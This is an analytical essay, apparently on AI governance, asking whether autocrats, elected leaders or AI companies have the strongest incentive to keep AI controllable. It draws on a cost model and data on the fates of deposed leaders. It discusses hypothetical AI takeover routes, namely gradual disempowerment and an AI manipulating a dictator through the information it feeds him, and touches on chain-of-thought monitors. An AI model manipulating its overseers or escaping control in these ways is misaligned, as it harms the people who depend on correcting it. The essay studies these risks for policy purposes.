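# Whether autocrats have stronger incentives than democracies or companies to keep AI controllable

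## What an incentive to keep AI controllable consists of

An AI system is controllable to the degree that people can direct it, correct it and shut it down, even when it is more capable than they are. Keeping it controllable takes money, computing power and time, and a fairly small number of heads of government and company executives decide how much to devote to it. AI governance researchers, who study how institutions should handle AI, disagree about which of these people have the best reason to do so, particularly about autocrats. If dictators want controllable AI for selfish reasons, other countries can count on that interest when negotiating with them, but counting on it would be a bad mistake if it doesn't exist.

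Autocrats arguably have a stronger incentive to keep AI controllable because they have more to lose. A deposed dictator may lose his freedom or his life, while a prime minister who loses an election keeps both. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, interviewed in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, points out that the biggest threat to autocrats has usually come from their own subordinates, and thinks an autocrat who gives AI too much power could become its puppet. Harari also thinks a centralised state is easier to seize. An AI that manipulated an American president would still face Congress, the courts, state governors and the press, but in a dictatorship it would need to manipulate only one paranoid man. The physicist Max Tegmark argued in CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024) that Beijing would have reason not to build human-level general AI even if the United States did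 not exist, because it wants to stay in control. According to the South China Morning Post, Elon Musk said he told Chinese leaders much the same in 2023. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes a related argument about the tools of repression, that secret police cannot threaten software into confessing or complying.

Others are much less reassured because of how dictatorships have handled dangerous technology. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, in Foreign Affairs' *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), recall that Chernobyl, the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War, resulted from a badly designed reactor, operators' mistakes and a bungled official response, in a state that had strong reasons to avoid it. On this view, autocrats are the last to hear bad news and overestimate their control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also describes a loop in which governments pay for surveillance, companies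 use the revenue and data to improve their products, and the governments then want more. Autocrats who buy these products want obedient AI, which does whatever a particular person or body orders, and may not welcome broadly safe AI, which stays correctable and avoids serious harm to people even when its operator orders harm.

One side of the debate focuses mainly on what a ruler stands to lose, and the other on what he notices and what he wants to buy. These three factors are separate, so a ruler can rate high on one and low on another.

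### Control, its loss and its price

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of everyone responsible for it and they cannot stop it. This is close to official usage. According to ASIS International's summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes loss of control as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control, with control expensive or impossible to regain. According to the think tank CSET, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as one of four risks that providers must always assess.

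The word "everyone" in the definition of loss of control excludes cases in which only some of the people responsible for an AI system lose control of it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It stresses that control is always relative to somebody, so one group can be in control of a situation that another group has lost control of. Suppose a general orders the army's AI systems to arrest the president, and they do it. The president has lost control in the paper's sense, but the systems obeyed one of the people responsible for them, so the event is a coup and falls outside the definition of loss of control. A ruler fears both coups and loss of control, and may well fear coups more.

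The safety tax is the capability, money and time that someone gives up to make an AI system more controllable. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) takes the phrase from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and uses it for the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent unaligned one. Machine-learning researchers often use the term more narrowly. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, and counts it as zero if performance does not fall. It reports a method that removes the tax by stripping out the part of a safety update that would hurt the model's reasoning and keeping the rest.

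Even when the tax in that sense is zero, safety can still take extra computing power. A smaller AI model that reasons for longer can match a bigger model on low effort, and a monitor can check its written reasoning more easily, but it uses more computing power. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls the difference a monitorability tax. In the reference case of Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an AI company uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% for research on stronger models and 5% for safety. Giving more to safety means either worsening service now or delaying stronger models. If customers give up about two months' worth of service over an 18-month sprint, and the company does the safety work early, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% on a milder starting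 assumption. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) predicts that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to add and reduces capability only slightly.

### Kinds of autocrat

An autocrat is a ruler whom voters cannot remove in a free election. Political scientists usually sort autocracies by who holds the real power. In a personalist regime, one person decides policy and appointments, as Muammar Gaddafi did in Libya. In a party regime, such as Vietnam's, a ruling party controls careers and the succession. The officer corps controls them in a military regime, such as Myanmar's after the 2021 coup, and the royal family controls them in a monarchy, such as Saudi Arabia's. Real regimes mix these types. China, for example, has a long-established ruling party and, since 2018, a presidency without term limits.

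All of these rulers need the support of a ruling coalition to stay in power, and that coalition is usually much smaller than an electorate. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) summarises work by the political scientist Milan Svolik, who identified revolution from below and coups from inside the palace as two principal threats to authoritarian regimes over the previous 70 years. The type of regime affects who loses power along with the leader. A member of a party's inner circle can hope to outlast the leader and may even replace him, but a personalist ruler's security chief often can't expect to survive the ruler's fall.

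### Extinction, displacement and disgrace

What a ruler would lose also depends on how control fails.

If AI kills everyone, a dictator, a prime minister and a chief executive have about the same personal exposure, meaning what each personally loses as distinct from what society loses. A dictator's precarious position doesn't increase his exposure. If anything, it reduces it, because a dictator who thinks he may be killed anyway has fewer safe years to lose.

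People might also survive but lose control to AI. This could happen suddenly, with the ruler becoming the AI's puppet, as in Harari's scenario. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route that requires no plot or takeover. Companies and states hand work and decisions to AI because it does them better, and those that hold back lose out to those that don't, until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. A dictator could lose far more than other people in either case. Citizens might live comfortably, at least for a while, and an elected leader would lose the rest of a term, but a dictator would lose the power that is his only protection from his enemies.

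The claim that autocrats will see the danger is harder to defend if they lose control to AI gradually. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI frees a ruler from the people who could overthrow him, so each step seems to increase his control until, at some late point, it no longer does.

Finally, an AI accident might kill many people, or wreck something important, and discredit the regime without ending human control. The obvious comparison is Chernobyl, which released 400 times as much radiation as the Hiroshima bomb, according to Drexel and Kelley. How much such a disaster hurts the ruler personally depends on whether the public finds out and whom it blames. A ruler who controls the press can therefore protect himself by hiding accidents instead of preventing them. An elected government or a listed company can try that too, but is less likely to succeed.

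The survival argument is strongest for displacement. It has some force for accidents and very little for extinction, which is a limitation because most economic work on AI risk tries to estimate the cost of extinction.

### A model of the decision

A small model helps to keep these considerations apart. A decision-maker chooses how much to spend on control. The ingredients are:

- s, the number of units of control bought (researchers, tests, monitoring, delay);
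- c, the private cost of one unit to the decision-maker, including capability and time forgone;
- p0, the risk of losing control if nobody spends anything;
- k, how much a unit of spending reduces the risk;
- L, the decision-maker's personal loss if control fails;
- b, the discount for delay, so that b = 0.5 means a future loss weighs half as much as one today;
- q, the ratio of perceived to true risk, so that q = 0.1 means the decision-maker sees a tenth of the danger.

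After s units of spending the true risk is p0·e^(−ks). Each unit removes the same fraction of whatever risk is left. With k = 0.5 that fraction is 39%, so the early units do most of the work. The decision-maker picks s to make this total as small as possible:

c·s + b·q·L·p0·e^(−ks)

The left-hand term is the bill for control, and the other is the loss he expects, as he sees it today. Spending one more unit adds c to the bill and takes k·b·q·L·p0·e^(−ks) off the expected loss. He should stop when the two are equal:

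c = k·b·q·L·p0·e^(−ks)

Solving for s gives the best level of spending:

s* = (1/k)·ln(k·b·q·L·p0/c)

If the logarithm is negative, s* is zero: even the first unit costs more than it seems to be worth, and the whole of p0 remains. Otherwise, putting s* back into p0·e^(−ks) gives the true risk that the decision-maker knowingly or unknowingly leaves in place:

remaining risk = c/(k·b·q·L)

The starting risk p0 does not appear in this expression, so a more dangerous technology makes the decision-maker spend more to bring the risk down to the same level. Perception, patience and personal stakes are perfect substitutes. Halving q raises the remaining risk exactly as much as halving L or doubling c does.

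Spending is a poor measure of motive when comparing safety budgets across countries or companies. Multiplying the stakes by ten adds only ln(10)/k units to s*, or 4.6 units when k = 0.5. Better tools, meaning a higher k, can also lower spending. As k rises, s* first increases because control becomes worth buying, then decreases because a little spending removes much of the risk. It peaks when k·b·q·L·p0/c reaches e, about 2.7.

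*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result that, under broad assumptions, the best investment in information security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The same bound holds for spending on AI control, because the ratio of that spending (c·s*) to the expected loss (b·q·L·p0) has the form ln(x)/x, which peaks at 1/e. The expected loss here is the loss as the decision-maker perceives and discounts it. A ruler with q = 0.1 can therefore be prudent by his own estimate and still never spend more than 3.7% of the properly perceived figure.

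The form of the model comes from the economist Charles Jones. His *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) applies it to a representative American whose remaining life is worth about 180 times a year's consumption. With a 1% extinction risk over a decade, half of which no amount of spending can remove, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, even without counting future generations. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls actual underinvestment colossal. Both papers concern what a society should spend, but particular people make that decision. When the model is applied to them instead of a representative citizen, L, b, q and c differ between a dictator, a president and a chief executive.

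The cost c should also be counted as the cost to the ruler personally. Paying safety researchers out of the treasury affects him little, but a year's delay to a surveillance system or a weapon may matter to him a great deal.

Even a benevolent planner would accept a higher risk of extinction from AI if the extinction would come later. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much risk such a planner would accept in exchange for AI that raised economic growth to 30% a year. If extinction would come at once, the limit is a 0.28% chance. If the AI resists correction and extinction may follow 50 years later, the limit is 1.2%, with an ordinary 3% discount rate. A politician focused on the next election, or a dictator worried about a coup, could discount the future far more steeply.

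### A worked example

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the following numbers only illustrate how they interact. All three actors have k = 0.5, c = 1 and p0 = 10%. The autocrat has the largest personal loss, because he may lose his life, and discounts the future only mildly, because he hopes to rule for decades. The elected leader loses less and discounts the future more. The company loses the least and sees four fifths of the risk.

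| Decision-maker | L | b | q | Spending (s*) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrat who sees the risk correctly | 1000 | 0.8 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.25% |
| Autocrat who sees a tenth of it | 1000 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.5% |
| Elected leader | 200 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.2 | 2% |
| AI company | 100 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 4.2% |

An autocrat who sees the risk accurately is much safer than the elected leader or the company. His stakes and patience together (b·L) come to 800, compared with 100 for the elected leader, so he becomes less safe than the leader only if he sees less than an eighth of the true risk. If he sees less than 6% of it, he is also less safe than the company. Below 2.5%, he spends nothing and leaves the full 10% risk in place.

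An eightfold error is plausible for a risk without a track record. Jones takes 1% as a baseline probability of extinction, and cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Informed people who can speak without fear therefore differ by nearly as much as it would take to cancel the autocrat's whole advantage. On these numbers, the ranking depends on beliefs about the risk at least as much as on stakes.

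The gap between the decision-makers also depends on the outcome. If the danger is extinction, so that L = 1000 for all three, the clear-sighted autocrat still leaves a 0.25% risk, but the elected leader leaves 0.4% and the company 0.42%, so most of the gap disappears. In practice each faces a mixture of extinction, displacement and disgrace. As long as the same precautions reduce the probabilities of all three by the same proportion, L·p0 becomes the sum of each outcome's loss times its probability.

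Jones's assumption that some risk cannot be removed also narrows the gap between the leaders. If half of p0 cannot be removed, everyone's remaining risk rises by five percentage points, to 5.25% for the clear-sighted autocrat and 7% for the elected leader. The elected leader's risk is then only a third higher than the autocrat's, instead of eight times as high, because a strong incentive reduces risk less when the technology for acting on it is poor.

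### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is the risk from rivals. It includes only the risk that the decision-maker creates himself, but a real decision-maker faces both. Suppose the clear-sighted autocrat, the elected leader and the company each build advanced AI, and a failure by any of them ruins all three. The chance that at least one fails is about 6.3%. It would still be about 6.1% if the autocrat's own systems were perfect, so his strong incentive to keep them controllable hardly protects him.

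Rivals also affect how much a developer gives up to keep AI controllable, because whoever slows down may lose the race. Jensen and colleagues model competitors who split computing power between performance, which raises the odds of winning, and safety, which lowers the odds of a disaster that hurts them all. The competitors can disagree about how hard safety is to achieve, and those who think it hard are called safety-conscious. Helping a competitor who is much more safety-conscious than the rest usually makes everyone safer, but if the difference is small, the help often makes things worse because it tightens the race. Helping a slightly more careful autocracy reach the frontier could therefore increase the danger. Chinese policy shows some sign of the same pressure. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that the balance between control and growth moves in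 cycles with the country's view of its own technological and economic position, which suggests that c, in the model's terms, changes over time.

The model also treats AI purely as a hazard and counts its benefits only as capability forgone. For a ruler, those benefits may include protection against losing power. AI that watches the population and the officer corps makes a revolt or a coup less likely, so giving up some of it to keep AI controllable makes both more likely. To move the clear-sighted autocrat from 0.25% to the elected leader's 2%, the cost per unit would have to be eight times as high (c = 8 instead of 1). The stakes that make him fear losing control of AI also make him want more of it, and which effect is larger is an empirical question.

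Groups make most of these decisions, and a politburo, cabinet or company board has no single L. Chin and colleagues treat such bodies as groups of smaller parties with their own goals, and count conflict between those goals as one way of losing control. A security minister whose budget and standing depend on a new surveillance system bears much of the loss from delaying it, and may bear little of the loss if it later goes wrong. Personalist regimes come closest to the model's lone decision-maker, but they are also the regimes where nobody else is in a position to correct the leader's q.

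## What rulers and elected leaders stand to lose

In the worked example, the autocrat's personal loss was five times the elected leader's. Those numbers were made up, but political scientists have counted what happens to leaders after they lose power, and the counts give a rough idea of how big the gap is and which leaders it applies to.

### What happens to leaders after they fall

Most of the evidence comes from Archigos, a dataset of political leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004 (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, *Introducing Archigos*, 2009). It lists the person who actually held power in each country, so Rafael Trujillo counts as ruler of the Dominican Republic even in years when somebody else was formally president. It also records the worst thing that happened to each leader within a year of losing office: exile, prison, death or none of these. Refuge in a foreign embassy counts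 as exile and house arrest counts as prison.

The one-year limit excludes punishment for things a leader did after leaving office, but it also excludes punishment that comes later for what the leader did in office. Augusto Pinochet, who gave up Chile's presidency in 1990, counts as unpunished, although British police arrested him in London in 1998.

Leaders' fates depend heavily on how they lose power. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) uses the data from 1919 to 2003 to compare regular exits, which follow a country's own rules (retirement, term limits, lost elections), with irregular ones, which break them (mostly coups, revolts, assassinations and invasions). About 8% of leaders who left regularly suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those who left irregularly. Of the 473 leaders who left irregularly, 83 died violently, as did one of the 1,298 who left regularly.

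A leader's fate also depends on what replaces the regime. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) combined Archigos data on leaders' fates with their own data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 to study the leaders in power when a regime collapsed.

| Group of leaders | Unpunished | Exile | Prison | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular exit, all countries (Goemans) | 92% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
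| Irregular exit, all countries (Goemans) | 20% | 41% | 22% | 18% |
| Autocrat whose regime gave way to democracy (Geddes and colleagues) | 60% | 23% | 11% | 6% |
| Autocrat whose regime gave way to another autocracy (Geddes and colleagues) | 27% | 38% | 22% | 14% |

The risk also varies widely among autocrats. Geddes and colleagues find that 69% of personalist rulers suffered one of these fates after losing power, but only 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes did, with monarchs and military rulers in between. A fallen leader's former allies usually decide what becomes of him if the regime survives, and his enemies decide if it collapses. When a democracy rather than a new autocracy takes over, a party leader's chance of escaping punishment rises from 36% to 80%, while a personalist's rises only from 16% to 36%. Personalists probably gain less because their regimes leave behind no party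 or professional army that could hold the new government to a promise of immunity. *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo 2014) reports that dictators whose own constitution stays in force under the new democracy are also less likely to face severe punishment.

*Accountable for what?* (Escribà-Folch 2013) puts the overall figure at 47% of dictators between 1946 and 2004. It finds that personalist rulers are more likely than other autocrats to die or go into exile, and that economic crises and military defeats make prison more likely. The penalty for crises and defeats is probably the closest parallel in this literature to a penalty for a botched AI project, since a serious AI accident would also be a failure that rivals could hold against the ruler.

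These percentages count exile as suffering, though it has often been comfortable. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, describes exile as historically a golden parachute: Ferdinand Marcos retired to Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier to the French Riviera and Idi Amin to a villa in Saudi Arabia. Some deposed rulers still live well in exile. Bashar al-Assad, who fled Syria for Moscow in December 2024, reportedly spends his time on fine dining, luxury shopping and video games, according to Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end* (2026). Excluding exile, the share of leaders who suffered falls from 80% to 40% after an irregular exit and from 8% to 2.5% after a regular one. Deposed rulers therefore typically lose less than the headline figure suggests, but the relative gap between the two kinds of exit is wider, about sixteenfold instead of tenfold.

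A dictator who loses control of his own surveillance system can go into exile in a friendly country, but if AI has escaped human control everywhere, he has nowhere to go.

### Elected leaders who went to prison

An elected leader can usually live comfortably even after a terrible failure in office. Goemans and colleagues mention Wim Kok, the Dutch prime minister who resigned over his country's responsibility in the Srebrenica massacre and later took well-paid seats on company boards. A prime minister who presided over an AI disaster could reasonably expect a similarly comfortable life afterward.

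Two recent cases look like counterexamples. In September 2025, Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced former president Jair Bolsonaro to 27 years in prison for plotting a coup after he lost the 2022 election. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, lost office in April 2025 when the Constitutional Court upheld his impeachment, and was in jail by July. Yoon fits the small group of leaders who leave office through legal procedures and are imprisoned within a year. Bolsonaro's sentence falls outside the one-year period that Archigos covers.

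However, both men got into trouble for trying to override the rules, and neither went to prison for governing badly. Elected leaders therefore face little personal risk for incompetence, including incompetence with AI, but a president who used AI to stay in office illegally would face more.

Holding elections does not guarantee a leader's safety everywhere either. Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016) reports that among African rulers deposed since the end of the Cold War, 23% went into exile, about 8% to jail and 5% to their deaths. In non-Western countries as a whole, the figures for jail and death were 6.5% and 2%. A leader's expectations depend on his country and its recent history as well as on its constitution.

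### Losing power to an AI

All these figures describe leaders who lost power to other people. They apply to leaders who lose power to AI only if other people can still punish those leaders.

Goemans points out that coup leaders have a reason to exile, jail or kill the leader they overthrow, who might otherwise gather supporters and come back. That reason applies in full if an AI accident or a hijacked security system gives plotters their chance, and a dictator then has far more to fear than a prime minister. But if AI pushed aside the whole human political system, every leader's exit would be irregular. A prime minister's safe retirement depends on courts, police and a successor who wants the same treatment later, and they would all have lost their power, as would the dictator's enemies. It is hard to know what an AI in that position would do with former leaders of either kind, and we can't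 tell from the record since 1875.

The survival argument is therefore best suited to partial displacement, in which the dictator loses his grip and his enemies keep theirs.

### Harari's argument about the weakest spot

Yuval Noah Harari bases his comparison between the lone dictator and the American president surrounded by checks on how dictators get information. A dictator cannot see the country for himself and depends on the people who report to him. In the past, some of those people isolated their ruler, controlled what reached him and governed through him. An AI that handled the reports could do the same. According to SuperSummary's guide to *Nexus*, Harari's 2024 book, he concludes that dictators are probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield".

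Some people draw a reassuring conclusion from this. If dictators are the most vulnerable, they should be the most careful, and Harari himself told Spotmedia that no dictator wants to build something stronger than he is without knowing how to control it. But wanting to avoid something and avoiding it are different matters, and there is a historical test. Autocrats have always known that their subordinates might overthrow them. They have had every reason to prevent it, and wide powers to do so. Goemans estimates the chance that a leader who came to power regularly, or irregularly, suffers irregular removal within five years if the country stays at peace and nothing else removes the leader first:

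| Type of government | Regular entry | Irregular entry |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary democracy | 5% | 8% |
| Presidential democracy | 9% | 14% |
| Autocracy | 14% | 21% |
| Mixed regime (part democratic, part autocratic) | 23% | 33% |
| Regime in transition | 25% | 36% |

Autocrats are more than twice as likely as parliamentary leaders to leave office this way, although they have much more to lose from it. Their caution may well have prevented many coups, but nobody can observe how many. Still, it has not made up for their weak position.

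Manipulation by an AI would be harder to guard against than a coup because, by Harari's own argument, it distorts what the ruler sees. A ruler who knows that his palace has a weak gate can post more guards there. In the model, a higher starting risk likewise leads him to spend more, but only if he sees it. More effective manipulation makes him feel safer, so he spends less.

A dictator can pay for testing and insist on an off-switch in his own office, but he can't easily reproduce the protection that democracies get from their institutions. A court or newspaper that is free to tell him his favourite adviser is deceiving him is also free to oppose him. The best substitute is probably to play several AI systems off against each other, as many personalist rulers already do with factions and security services, though this would help only if the systems did not all share the same flaws.

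Harari may overstate how hard it is for an AI to manipulate a democracy. Congress, the courts and the press are separate obstacles to an AI only if they don't all get their information from it. If legislators' staff, judges' clerks and reporters relied on the same few models, one kind of manipulation could reach all of them. Harari raises a similar concern in the same interview, saying that democracy collapses if most of the voices in a public conversation belong to bots and algorithms.

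If this argument is right, a dictator would be cautious about dangers that look familiar to him, such as a weapon that a general could turn on him or a system that only a foreign supplier can switch off.

A dictator would probably be much less cautious about an AI adviser that has been useful for years and tells him what he likes to hear. His vulnerability would then put him in danger without making him much more careful. It would also endanger other countries, because an AI that controlled him would control his army. That harm to other countries is not part of what he personally stands to lose.

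### Extinction threatens everyone equally

Because extinction would cost a president and a dictator about the same, the difference in their exposure exists only for lesser failures.

The more likely it is that a failure of control leads to extinction, the more this weakens the case for autocratic caution. In the worked example, the autocrat loses 1000 in a lesser failure and the elected leader loses 200. Assuming each would lose 1000 in an extinction, the autocrat's average loss is 1000 however likely extinction is. If one failure in ten causes extinction, the elected leader's average loss is 280, less than a third of the autocrat's. It rises to 600 if half of failures cause extinction, and to 920, nearly the same as the autocrat's, if nine in ten do.

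If uncontrolled AI would probably kill everyone, we shouldn't expect dictators to be keener than presidents to prevent it. The claim that autocrats have a special incentive fits much better with Harari's outlook. He thinks it extremely unlikely that a single computer will decide to kill all humans, and is more afraid of surveillance empires and of people being trapped in illusions created by AI.

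If the objection is right, autocrats still have a strong reason to be careful, but not a stronger one than elected leaders have. Some difference may remain, because some precautions work against several kinds of failure. A dictator who funds better off-switches because he fears losing power also makes extinction less likely. But he could also protect himself in ways that don't help anyone else. Keeping AI away from his bodyguards and communications makes it harder for an AI to depose him without making it harder for one to design a pathogen.

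### Gambling for resurrection

A ruler with a great deal to lose may also become reckless. A leader who expects to fall takes a big risk because success might save him and failure would leave him little worse off. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection, and a 1994 article by George Downs and David Rocke applied the idea to war. Goemans's *War and Punishment* (2000) used the punishment leaders expected to explain why the German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after they realised they were losing. The risk of losing office was not enough to explain it, since they might have lost office either way. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, by Debs and Goemans, later included the consequences of losing office in a formal model of war.

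For example, Idi Amin invaded Tanzania in 1978 mainly to deal with a threat from his own army, according to contemporaries cited by Goemans. Uganda's economy was collapsing and Amin was purging his inner circle. After his vice-president had a suspicious car accident, two army regiments revolted, and Amin sent troops across the border to pursue the survivors. Tanzania counterattacked and drove him from power, and he ended up in exile in Saudi Arabia.

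The theory assumes that a doomed leader has nothing left to lose, but Goemans's figures show that this is often wrong. In the first year, the risk of irregular removal is about eight times as high after defeat in war as in peace, other things being equal. Goemans argues that this refutes Downs and Rocke's version of the theory. Yet leaders who start conflicts have a lower risk of irregular removal, perhaps because the likely plotters are away at the front, so a gamble can still make sense for a leader who is already in enough trouble.

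A little arithmetic shows how much trouble is enough. Let r be the ruler's risk of ruin if he does nothing drastic, r_w his risk if the gamble succeeds and r_f his risk if it fails. He improves his chances by gambling if the probability of success is higher than

(r_f − r)/(r_f − r_w)

Goemans estimates that the leader of a mixed regime who came to power irregularly faces a risk in the first year of 15% at peace, 2% after starting and winning a war, and 37% after starting and losing one, though the figure for victory is very uncertain. Such a leader should want at least a 63% chance of winning before starting a war. If his risk at peace were 35% and the other two figures were unchanged, a 6% chance would be enough.

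The gamble could be a hasty deployment of AI, such as an untested system for finding conspirators, where failure means certain ruin. A ruler with a 15% risk of ruin should insist on an 87% chance of success. One who faces an 80% risk should accept anything above 20%, so he would deploy a system that he expected to fail disastrously almost four times in five. The calculation doesn't change if failure would be worse for everybody else, even if it would cause human extinction, because he already expects to lose his life.

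By contrast, a prime minister who is certain to lose the next election does not face ruin. Goemans and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found little evidence of gambling partly because they treated losing office as the worst outcome for any leader.

The obvious way to make a reckless AI deployment less attractive to a desperate ruler is to offer him a safe way out. Geddes and colleagues argue that outsiders might push a military or party regime towards democracy by cutting aid, but would probably have to offer a personalist dictator safe exile as well. The offer would also reduce the personal risk that is supposed to make a ruler careful, but it seems worthwhile when he is close to falling.

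### Which rulers should be careful and which should gamble

A secure personalist ruler is likely to favor caution, because he has the most to lose if he falls and no present need to take chances. The optimistic argument describes this kind of autocrat, and it holds for him as long as he sees the danger.

The head of an established ruling party has a weaker but probably steadier incentive to keep AI controllable. His colleagues may let him retire if he alone loses power, so he has less to fear from an embarrassment that ends his career than from a disaster that brings down the party. He also has less reason to gamble. Military rulers also tend to have a way out. Geddes and colleagues find them more willing than other autocrats to negotiate their departure.

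Personalist rulers who are already in serious danger should be more inclined to gamble than to be cautious, especially if they took power by force, face an economic crisis or are losing a war. Goemans's estimates suggest that most autocrats are not in this position most of the time. But a secure ruler can become desperate within months, most likely during a war or domestic crisis, when an untested AI system would also look most useful. A foreign government that had relied on his caution could no longer do so at that point.

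Most elected leaders have too little at stake personally for either effect to be strong. The exceptions are those who expect to be prosecuted after they leave office. Their reason to stay in power is similar to an autocrat's, and they may control the AI systems of a much more powerful state than Amin's Uganda.

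## How far ahead rulers, elected governments and companies look

Safety research and delay require sacrifices now, but the disaster they could prevent may be years away. How much a decision-maker sacrifices therefore depends partly on whether he expects to be in charge when it comes. In the worked example, the autocrat discounts the future least (b = 0.8) because he hopes to rule for decades, but most autocrats don't rule that long.

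### The ruler as owner of the country

Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) makes the classic argument that a dictator can be far-sighted. Olson starts with a monarchist in an Italian village, who said that a king owns his country and so repairs it, as a homeowner repairs bad wiring. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because somebody else will rob the place next time. A stationary bandit robs the same people every year through taxes, so he gets more in the long run if he leaves them enough to save and invest and keeps other thieves away. Olson's example is Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his subjects heavily but suppressed banditry. Most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits.

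Such a ruler still provides less protection than his subjects would want, because he collects only part of the benefit. If taxes bring him a third of any rise in national income, he stops spending on public goods once another dollar would raise that income by less than three dollars. By the same logic, a ruler who bore a third of the damage from an AI accident would not pay for a precaution that prevented less than three dollars of damage for each dollar spent.

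The ruler also has to expect to stay in power. Suppose a factory is worth 100 to a ruler who seizes it and yields 5 a year in tax if he leaves it alone. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last 30 years gains more by leaving it alone, because he would collect 150 in tax. One who expects to last ten years would collect only 50, so he gains more by seizing it. Olson concludes that a ruler with no reason to think about the future has the same incentives as a roving bandit.

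*Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996) tested this on data from 1969 to 1990. It used six measures of how safe property and contracts were, including risk ratings sold to foreign investors, currency depreciation, and the share of their money that people kept in banks rather than in cash. Within the same country, five of the six measures were better the longer an autocrat had been in power. Only one was clearly better the longer an elected leader had been in office.

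Able rulers might both stay in power longer and govern better, which would produce the same pattern even if long horizons had no effect. Clague and colleagues tested this by controlling for each autocrat's eventual total time in power, a rough measure of ability, and the link with time served so far mostly held. However, the data leave out most communist countries, which is a weakness because China is the autocracy that matters most for AI. Property is also an easier case than AI control, because protecting it brings a ruler tax revenue every year, while the only reward for spending on AI control is avoiding a disaster.

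### How long autocrats expect to last

In the data that Geddes and colleagues used, an autocrat lasts about seven years on average before being ousted. The yearly chance of ouster, excluding natural deaths and foreign invasions, is about 5% for monarchs and 16% to 20% for military rulers. According to *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, leaders who took power in a coup lasted about 5.4 years on average, while those who illegally extended their power while in office lasted a further 10.8 years.

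The risk of a coup falls the longer an autocrat rules. Clague and colleagues put the chance of a coup attempt, successful or not, at 32% in an autocrat's first year, 20% in his second, and below 10% in most years after the sixth. They explain that an officer obeys the ruler because he expects the other officers to obey, and he becomes more confident of this the longer they all do so. A dictator in his first year therefore has little reason to invest in projects that take years to produce results, while one who has ruled for fifteen years has much more.

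Even an old ruler can expect to live long enough to care about AI in the near future, though not about AI in 30 years. In the life tables that Clague and colleagues consulted, an 80-year-old American man could expect to live for more than five more years.

Succession is a harder problem. Olson points out that an absolute ruler can't tolerate a body strong enough to choose and install his successor, because it would also be strong enough to remove him. Dictatorships are therefore prone to succession crises. A dictator without an heir has little selfish reason to care about what follows him, whereas a king who expects his son to inherit does have one. *Property rights in dictatorships* reports that monarchies protect property relatively well, even compared with democracies, and attributes this to dynastic succession and to elites who know they will keep their places.

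A ruling party can also lengthen an autocracy's time horizon. Autocratic regimes last about twice as long as individual autocrats, and Clague and colleagues argue that a party or a royal family has an interest in the country's distant future that a lone dictator lacks. But the party's long horizon affects policy only if the leader's colleagues can hold him to it. The end of term limits in China gave Xi Jinping more reason to think about the 2030s, but probably made it harder for anyone else to plan for his succession.

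### Elections and the institutions that outlast them

Olson concedes that elected leaders may look even less far ahead than the typical autocrat. In the standard theory, which the economist William Nordhaus set out in 1975, a government that wants re-election stimulates the economy before the vote and leaves the economic costs for afterwards. Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1990 that this can happen even if voters are rational. Voters cannot observe at once how competent their leaders are, so leaders try to look competent by moving money towards things voters will notice before polling day and away from investments that pay off later. They would usually move money away from AI control too, especially because voters tend to neglect prevention.

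The evidence makes elected governments look less short-sighted than the theory does. Adi Brender and Allan Drazen found in 2005 that budget deficits grow in election years across a large group of democracies, but that the effect comes entirely from new democracies and disappears among established ones. Voters in established democracies may be better at noticing when a government runs a deficit to win votes, or may have more information with which to punish it. Their governments could still change what they buy before an election without changing total spending, and a change in AI safety spending would be too small to show up in the deficit.

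Democracies also have institutions whose time horizons don't depend on the leader's. A party wants to win elections held after its current leader retires. Civil servants keep their jobs when ministers change, and legislators have given some decisions, such as setting interest rates, to independent agencies because politicians facing an election would be tempted to make them badly.

Clague and colleagues find that a new autocrat protects property better than a new democracy on four of their six measures, while a democracy that has lasted 25 years does better on four of six than an autocrat who has ruled that long. How far ahead a leader looks matters less in an old democracy because courts stop him from seizing property. If AI control worked the same way, it wouldn't matter much that a prime minister was thinking only a few months ahead.

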